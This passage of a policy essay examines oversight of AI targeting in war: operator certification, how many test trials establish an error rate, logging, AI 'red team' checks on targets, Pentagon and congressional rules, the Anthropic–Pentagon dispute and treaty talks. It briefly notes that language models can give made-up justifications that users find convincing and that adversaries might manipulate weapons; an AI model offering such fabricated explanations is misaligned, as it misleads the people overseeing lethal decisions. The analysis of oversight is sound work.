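Probasco and colleagues recommend that operators train in safe settings before gaining practical experience. Those who work on lethal decisions would also have to pass tailored examinations before their unit commander qualified them. The qualification should match the person's role, because a trained intelligence officer may notice an error in a language model's summary that a senior commander, who knows the sources less well, would miss.

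Whole units would also need repeated certification, because the conditions they work in can change even if the software stays the same. Programs that had predicted shopping and traffic well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. War disrupts habits at least as much, so a certificate could expire when a unit moves to new terrain, the enemy changes its methods or the supplier updates the model.

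CSET also wants commanders to set the time, place and circumstances in which a unit may use the software, and to be able to withdraw it when conditions change. They can withdraw it only if their staff can still work without it, and keeping up those skills takes training time that the software was supposed to save. Examinations can also become a formality, especially if units practise on the same few cases, so the share of planted errors that a unit catches would be a useful second measure.

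For investigators to reconstruct a strike that went wrong, the log needs to preserve the data and the version of the model as well as the name of the person who approved the strike. Investigators can then run the program again with one piece of evidence removed. If a nomination disappears when they take out a single phone record, they know it depended on that record. Asking a language model to explain its output is a poor substitute because, as Probasco and colleagues note, such models can produce made-up justifications that users find convincing.

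Detailed logs need secure storage, because an enemy who stole them would learn how the force chooses targets. Officers may also leave their doubts out of the logs if they expect the logs to end their careers. CSET recommends that each unit have an officer who reports AI failures to a central collection, much as safety officers report accidents. It suggests making some reports public, so that other forces can avoid the same failures and governments can explain a malfunction that might look like aggression.

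### How many tests are enough

A military that wants to use software to nominate or attack targets should first find out how often it is wrong. Suppose it wants to be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of *n* independent trials without an error would be 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. The military needs enough trials to bring that chance below 5 percent:

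**0.999ⁿ < 0.05, so n > ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994**

A program needs about 3,000 error-free trials to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one error occurs, it needs about 4,700 trials to reach the same confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 error-free trials. A program that passed the first test could still attack the wrong target 13 times in a campaign of 13,000 strikes.

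Collecting 3,000 images is easy, but they may not amount to 3,000 independent trials. If they show 100 sites from 30 angles each, and the program is either right or wrong about a whole site, the military has run only 100 trials. If the program makes no errors in those trials, the military can conclude only that the error rate is below about 3 percent.

The trials also have to resemble the war in which the system would be used. A perfect score in a desert in summer is weak evidence of how it would perform in a city in winter. A force that wanted the same assurance separately for desert, forest, city and snow would need 12,000 trials in total. Simulations can supply some of these, but Probasco and colleagues point out that simulations imitate missiles and ships much better than human behaviour.

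Testers must also know the right answer for every trial. In the Ukrainian mine trial, scrap metal in the ground made false alarms difficult to count, even though the organisers knew exactly where they had put each item. It is far harder to assemble 3,000 cases in which somebody knows for certain whether a man was a fighter. This is a strong reason to let software nominate tanks as targets long before it nominates people.

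A civilian alert can pass a much easier test, because it adds to the existing checks and is useful even if it misses some people. If a force will accept an alert that misses fewer than one group of civilians in five, it can be 95 percent confident that the alert meets that standard after 100 realistic trials with no more than 13 misses. The force would have to test false alarms separately. Even so, useful warning tools could be ready years before software that anyone could trust to choose whom to attack.

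### Using AI to check AI

A 2026 essay in War on the Rocks argues that Western militaries cannot use AI at full speed while keeping their present form of oversight. It proposes redesigning oversight with AI's help, and argues that the result could be better than what people manage alone. An AI program would act as a "live red team", a standing opponent that tests every recommended target against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. It could also find similar past cases or warn that a strike would offend an ally.

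British targeting doctrine separates two questions that such a program would have to address. A legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. In the essay's hypothetical example, an enemy commander responsible for many deaths is staying near a treasured cultural site. He is in secret ceasefire talks and is about to leave for an unknown destination. A strike would be lawful but would almost certainly end the talks.

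A program with access to that information could remind a tired staff that the talks exist. The essay accepts that no algorithm can decide whether killing the man is worth losing the talks. So its claim that oversight can improve without slowing down holds for finding facts and precedents, but not for weighing them. If the program raises a serious objection to one target in ten, a day with 1,000 strikes produces 100 objections for people to consider. At 20 minutes each, that is more than 33 hours of work, which several people could share but would need time set aside to do.

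The challenger also has to be independent. If it had relied on the same database as the targeting software, which listed the school in Minab as a naval base, it might not have flagged the target. It would need other sources, such as public maps, and preferably a different supplier. Developers would also have to measure how often it flagged sound targets, since a program that flags everything is useless.

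The essay acknowledges a "triage trap", in which software narrows the options before the commander sees any of them. A commander who carefully reviews the ten targets on the screen still won't see a better option that the program ranked eleventh. One remedy is to have staff regularly examine a random sample of what the program left out. This takes time too, but it can show whether the program keeps discarding the less violent options.

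### Misuse, pressure and the cost of waiting

A tool that maps civilian life can also find targets. The record of daily routines that Lewis and Ilachinski propose could show that a suspect is probably an aid worker, but it could also show when he is at home with his family. Designers can limit the danger by storing places and numbers of people without names, and by letting targeting staff ask only whether civilians are likely to be near a given point. This would protect a clinic or a crowded street, but would do less for someone like the driver in Kabul, whose own movements were the only evidence of his innocence. A fuller record would protect people like him better, but it would also be more dangerous. Aid organisations may also stop sharing their locations if they think an army uses them to choose targets.

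Commanders may also lift the caps when a war goes badly. Israel reportedly halved the human intelligence it required for Lavender's targets at the start of the war in Gaza, when such a rule mattered most. Good design cannot stop a determined commander, but it can require a name, a reason and an end date for the decision. The software could let a commander double the cap for 24 hours, then restore the original cap unless the commander signed again, so that an emergency rule would not become permanent because nobody remembered to cancel it.

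An enemy may not wait for a 24-minute review, so a force needs a faster route for targets such as a rocket launcher about to fire. That route needs its own cap, or staff will soon label every target urgent. Armed forces would also have to keep the exact review times secret, because an enemy who knew them could fire and move just before a review ended.

Pausing a strike can lead to soldiers' deaths, and how many die depends on when the pauses occur. In the earlier example, a civilian alert interrupted 140 of 1,000 strikes and was right 45 times. Suppose troops were under fire during 14 of those 140 pauses. If each of the 14 carried a 2 percent chance of a soldier's death, about one soldier would die because of the alerts in every 3,600 strikes. Most commanders could accept that for the chance to spare civilians in 45 of every 1,000 strikes. If the chance were 30 percent, about four soldiers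 would die in every 1,000 strikes, and many commanders would refuse.

A force can largely avoid this drawback by letting crews skip the pause, but not the alert, while troops are under fire. The exemption should end when the incoming fire stops, because some crews in Afghanistan kept attacking after it had stopped.

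## Who can make armed forces keep to these conditions

A cap on approvals or an age limit on target data restrains a commander only if someone else can detect a violation and act on it. In the United States, that could be Congress, a Pentagon office, or a company that supplies the software. Governments could also agree on limits with each other.

### The Pentagon's rules and its reasons for speed

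Under Directive 3000.09, the main American rule on autonomous weapons, senior officials review each new system before development and again before units receive it, though the deputy secretary can waive this review in urgent cases. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has lacked a clear definition. The phrase gives reviewers no standard for rejecting a weapon that allows its operator 20 seconds to decide instead of 20 minutes.

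Because the directive leaves out programs like Maven, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system itself. This would bring the reviews much closer to the stage where the Minab error passed through.

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, issued on 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The memorandum calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the update might relax the rules for non-lethal or lower-risk systems, because requiring human judgement has long caused conflict between fast purchasing and legal review. Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon how it would balance rapid adoption against the risk that an adversary could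 manipulate a weapon into killing civilians or friendly troops. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update.

The Pentagon had already changed its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. According to the Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a person currently starts each action, but the new doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them. This reverses the rule that only a person may start an attack and software may only stop one.

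The Pentagon says American forces may need completely autonomous systems because it expects future wars to move very fast and adversaries' AI to improve greatly. A force that takes an hour to pass on an enemy launcher's position may lose troops to that launcher. The Pentagon also expects AI to improve accuracy by filling gaps in intelligence and comparing data from several sensors to check reports. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA* reports that in June the Pentagon announced tools to "compress" the time between receiving intelligence and giving commanders informed options, and said the tools would not select or attack targets by themselves.

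Speed can help civilians too. If analysts confirm that a courtyard is empty, an attack two minutes later is safer than one two hours later, when a family may have come home. That is a reason to shorten the time between the last check and the attack, but not to shorten the check.

Critics doubt that the Pentagon will keep those two things separate. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, writing for Tech Policy Press, argues that people find it harder to notice and correct errors as linked systems run faster. She adds that some military software resembles a video game and gives units more weapons for scoring hits. A unit that gets no reward for rejecting bad targets has little reason to use the time it saves to check for them.

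The Pentagon's doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI and holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't provide them. It therefore tells commanders clearly to raise the tempo, but only in general terms to be careful.

### The civilian-harm plan

The 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm came closer to an internal check because it assigned people to look for mistakes. The Pentagon was supposed to complete the plan's 11 objectives by the end of 2025, but its inspector general reported in May 2026 that it had fully achieved none of them. According to Al Jazeera's Arabic account of the findings, 133 actions were unfinished. The Pentagon had stopped funding a platform for recording civilian harm, and the plan's steering committee no longer met.

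In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, but officials began winding down the work without waiting for an answer. The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law also requires. Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reports that Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leaders they were breaking the law. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll replied that the Pentagon remained committed to reducing harm and suggested that some of the disruption came from reorganisation.

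Driscoll's explanation is hard to reconcile with the staff numbers. The centre shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, according to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, which summarises reporting by The Intercept. Al Jazeera reports that Wes Bryant, who used to lead the centre's civilian harm assessments, said the Pentagon's civilian-harm programmes had lost about 90 percent of their jobs. The remaining staff may not investigate the Minab strike. Airwars tried to send its evidence of civilian casualties to Southern Command, which runs operations in Latin America, but learned that the command had no way to handle it.

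Soldiers now use Maven and another AI program, AskSage, for some of the centre's former work of assessing where civilians are. In principle, a policy of selective acceleration should favour this use. But most of the people who could have told whether the programs were missing clinics or schools have gone. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also scrapped a database of civilian harm, which testers would have needed to compare the software's assessments with what later happened.

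The cuts came alongside looser rules on force. More than a dozen current and former national security staff told Allam that changes under the Trump administration included letting lower-ranking officers authorise lethal force and widening the categories of permitted targets. Even a reviewer who checks the evidence carefully will approve more strikes if more kinds of people count as targets.

Some outside pressure has had an effect. Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the programme, and that criticism of the deaths since then may lead him to restore part of it. The inspector general's report also recorded that military commands linked the work to the success of their missions. Officers who think civilian deaths lose wars may do more than a legal duty to keep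 such a programme in place.

The law also requires an annual count of civilian deaths, and the Pentagon still produces one, acknowledging one death in 2023, two in 2024 and 153 in 2025. For the latest count, its staff relied on intelligence, imagery and public reports, and did not visit the sites or interview anyone, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) notes that another 18 incidents were still under investigation in August. The count shows that something went badly wrong in 2025, but it is too incomplete to show whether a particular program raised or lowered the civilian harm rate.

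### Congress

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules on military AI as part of its draft of the annual defence bill. They largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. Senator Mark Kelly also added a provision to keep lethal force under human authority, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. The Arms Control Association lists the main requirements:

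- **Supervision:** operators can monitor a system, intervene and stop it, and take manual control if it fails.
- **Records:** the system keeps the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
- **Testing:** the Pentagon's independent testing office checks performance in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts.
- **Incident log:** the Pentagon collects failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place.
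- **Nuclear weapons:** AI may not make a decision to launch or detonate one.

The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it would hardly slow the adoption of military AI. But it would give investigators much of what they need after a bad strike. The listed requirements include no minimum review time and no age limit for target data, the two conditions most relevant to Minab. Wilbanks and Ramming Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, also find important gaps in the Senate's proposals.

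Meeting the testing requirement depends on funding. The Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the testing office's funding by two thirds. If realistic trials of one system take the office's whole staff four months, it can test three systems a year now and one a year after the cut. The law could then require tests that the office doesn't have time to carry out properly.

In September, witnesses at a congressional human rights commission hearing on AI targeting warned that human approval alone may not guarantee control, Oliverio reports. The commission can publicise such a warning but cannot legislate. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the defence bill.

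On 2 December the bill was still in its final negotiations, and party leaders were considering combining it with a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. Negotiators could keep, change or drop the Senate committee's rules on AI. The main disputes are over total spending and possible new military action against Iran, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), so negotiators may trade the rules away for something they care about more.

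The Pentagon is preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth proposed in October. A memo from early December sets out steps to establish the command by next October and to ask Congress to give it its own purchasing powers. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support for the plan in Congress looks weak. Lawmakers could use this as leverage, for example by granting the purchasing powers only if the command publishes the error rates of the systems it buys.

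Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take over in January. Reed and Smith are in line to lead the two armed services committees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). They will be able to call hearings and demand documents, including the unpublished report on Minab. Passing a law over the president's veto would be much harder, because it takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats and their allies had won at least 255 House seats and 55 Senate seats by mid-November, so they would need up to 35 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate.

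Congress required the civilian protection centre by law, but the Pentagon emptied it, which suggests that a law alone may not be enough. Funding is a stronger tool, because Congress can withhold part of a budget until the Pentagon delivers a report or fills a post.

### Suppliers

A company can refuse to sell software for uses it considers unsafe. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, tried this with the Pentagon. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a policy written for government customers, and that September it demanded to use Claude for "all lawful uses". *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, in The Vanguard USA, describes a court petition in which Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

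The Pentagon held that it must be free to use any technology it acquires for any lawful purpose, and that private companies should not dictate how it fights. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and a commander who relies on a program needs to know that it won't refuse a task in the middle of an operation.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that the military should make operational decisions. He said that the two exceptions concerned broad kinds of use, and that today's AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. A supplier often knows its product's weaknesses better than the buyer does, but it could warn the buyer about them and leave the decision to the buyer. Amodei's point about reliability is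 therefore a stronger argument for requiring suppliers to disclose weaknesses than for letting them forbid uses.

The talks failed, and early in 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries. The designation barred military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The Pentagon kept using Claude in the bombing of Iran, as The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* noted in March.

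Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and two courts reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation as illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She pointed out that days before the designation Hegseth had proposed forcing the company to supply its technology, which made little sense if he feared sabotage, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to block tasks the department considered authorised, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

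Anthropic asked the Washington court in October to reconsider. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that all its judges would probably hear the case.

Even if Anthropic won completely, suppliers would not be a reliable check. Lin herself wrote that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. The June memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit government use, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). If a rival sells its model for all lawful uses, only the law and the Pentagon's own directive limit how the Pentagon uses it.

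Anthropic's restriction would also not have covered most of the targeting in this dispute. Claude ranked targets inside Maven, and Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare did not prevent this, presumably because people approved the strikes. Suppliers may do more good by designing systems that show the age of every image or record every override. A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report incidents, which would use their knowledge without giving them a veto over operations.

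### Britain

Britain has similar ambitions and even less data. Since 2022, its stated policy has been to keep "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets, a phrase as flexible as the American one. Project ASGARD has the measurable aim of making the army ten times more lethal. In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) raises concerns about human control and civilian casualties under these plans, and criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm.

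The missing records may be the more basic problem. Britain has acknowledged a single civilian death from its air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. If the true number was much higher, its defence ministry has no reliable baseline for judging new software. Suppose faster targeting doubled civilian deaths from 20 a year to 40, and the ministry detected one in 20. Its count would rise from one to two, which anyone could attribute to chance.

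Britain could fix this without waiting for an ally or a treaty. Each year it could investigate a random sample of its own strikes, including those nobody has complained about, and publish how many harmed civilians.

### The treaty talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already restricts mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts agreed by consensus on a report with elements for a future agreement, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). The experts' report did not settle whether that agreement would be legally binding. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) sets out the next step campaigners wanted, a one-year mandate to negotiate a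 binding protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

The convention's review conference in November did not go that far. Its members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross saw the outcome as a missed opportunity. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people.

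More than 100 countries favoured a treaty, but the convention works by consensus, so a few countries can block one. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reports that Russia drew out the talks and that the United States also opposed binding rules. Supporters could negotiate outside the convention, as governments did when they banned landmines in 1997. They would get stronger rules sooner, but probably without Russia or the United States.

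Any such treaty would also cover only autonomous weapons. A state could sign a strict one, and its army could still use a decision-support system such as Lavender or Maven to approve 1,000 targets a day.

### Nuclear pledges

Nuclear powers have found it easier to promise human control. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. Each government has an interest in keeping such a promise, because no leader wants a program to start a nuclear war without their approval.

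The agreement between Biden and Xi to keep humans in control covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The Senate committee's text would turn that promise into American law, but it leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. Neither text would prevent a president from deciding to use nuclear weapons because of a false warning.

### Why limits on speed are hard to verify

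Satellites let inspectors count missile silos but not check how long an officer looked at a file. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) notes that public information often does not show how far people were involved in a particular attack. A change of settings may allow a drone that needed an operator's approval one day to fire without it the next. Governments also disagree about which weapons count as autonomous, and *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) finds the same difficulty within the United States.

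Suppose two countries agree that no reviewer may approve more than 20 targets in a shift, and satellite images then show that one of them hit 325 targets in a day. The craters would look the same whether 17 reviewers had kept to the limit or one officer had approved every target, so the images can't establish whether the country complied.

Records could reduce doubt about whether armed forces keep to these conditions. When an officer approves a strike, the army could send a neutral body a digital fingerprint of the strike's record. This is a short code that reveals nothing about the record's contents but no longer matches if anyone edits them. After a disputed strike, investigators would ask for the record and check it against the code. They could also compare the number of codes with the number of strikes visible from space to find unrecorded strikes. An army would first have to keep such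 records, and the Pentagon has said it cannot tell whether it used AI in particular strikes.

This method would reveal altered, backdated and missing records, but not whether the officer studied the evidence or just waited 24 minutes and pressed the button. An army at war would also hesitate to open its targeting files to people its enemy had helped to choose.

Allies that supply bombs or intelligence are in a better position to ask for this. They could require the recipient to keep these records and to show a random sample to the supplier's inspectors. If the recipient refused, or the sample showed that people were approving strikes within seconds, the supplier could stop deliveries. The United States could have done this in Gaza, where Israel depended on American weapons and had no rival army with which to negotiate a limit on speed.
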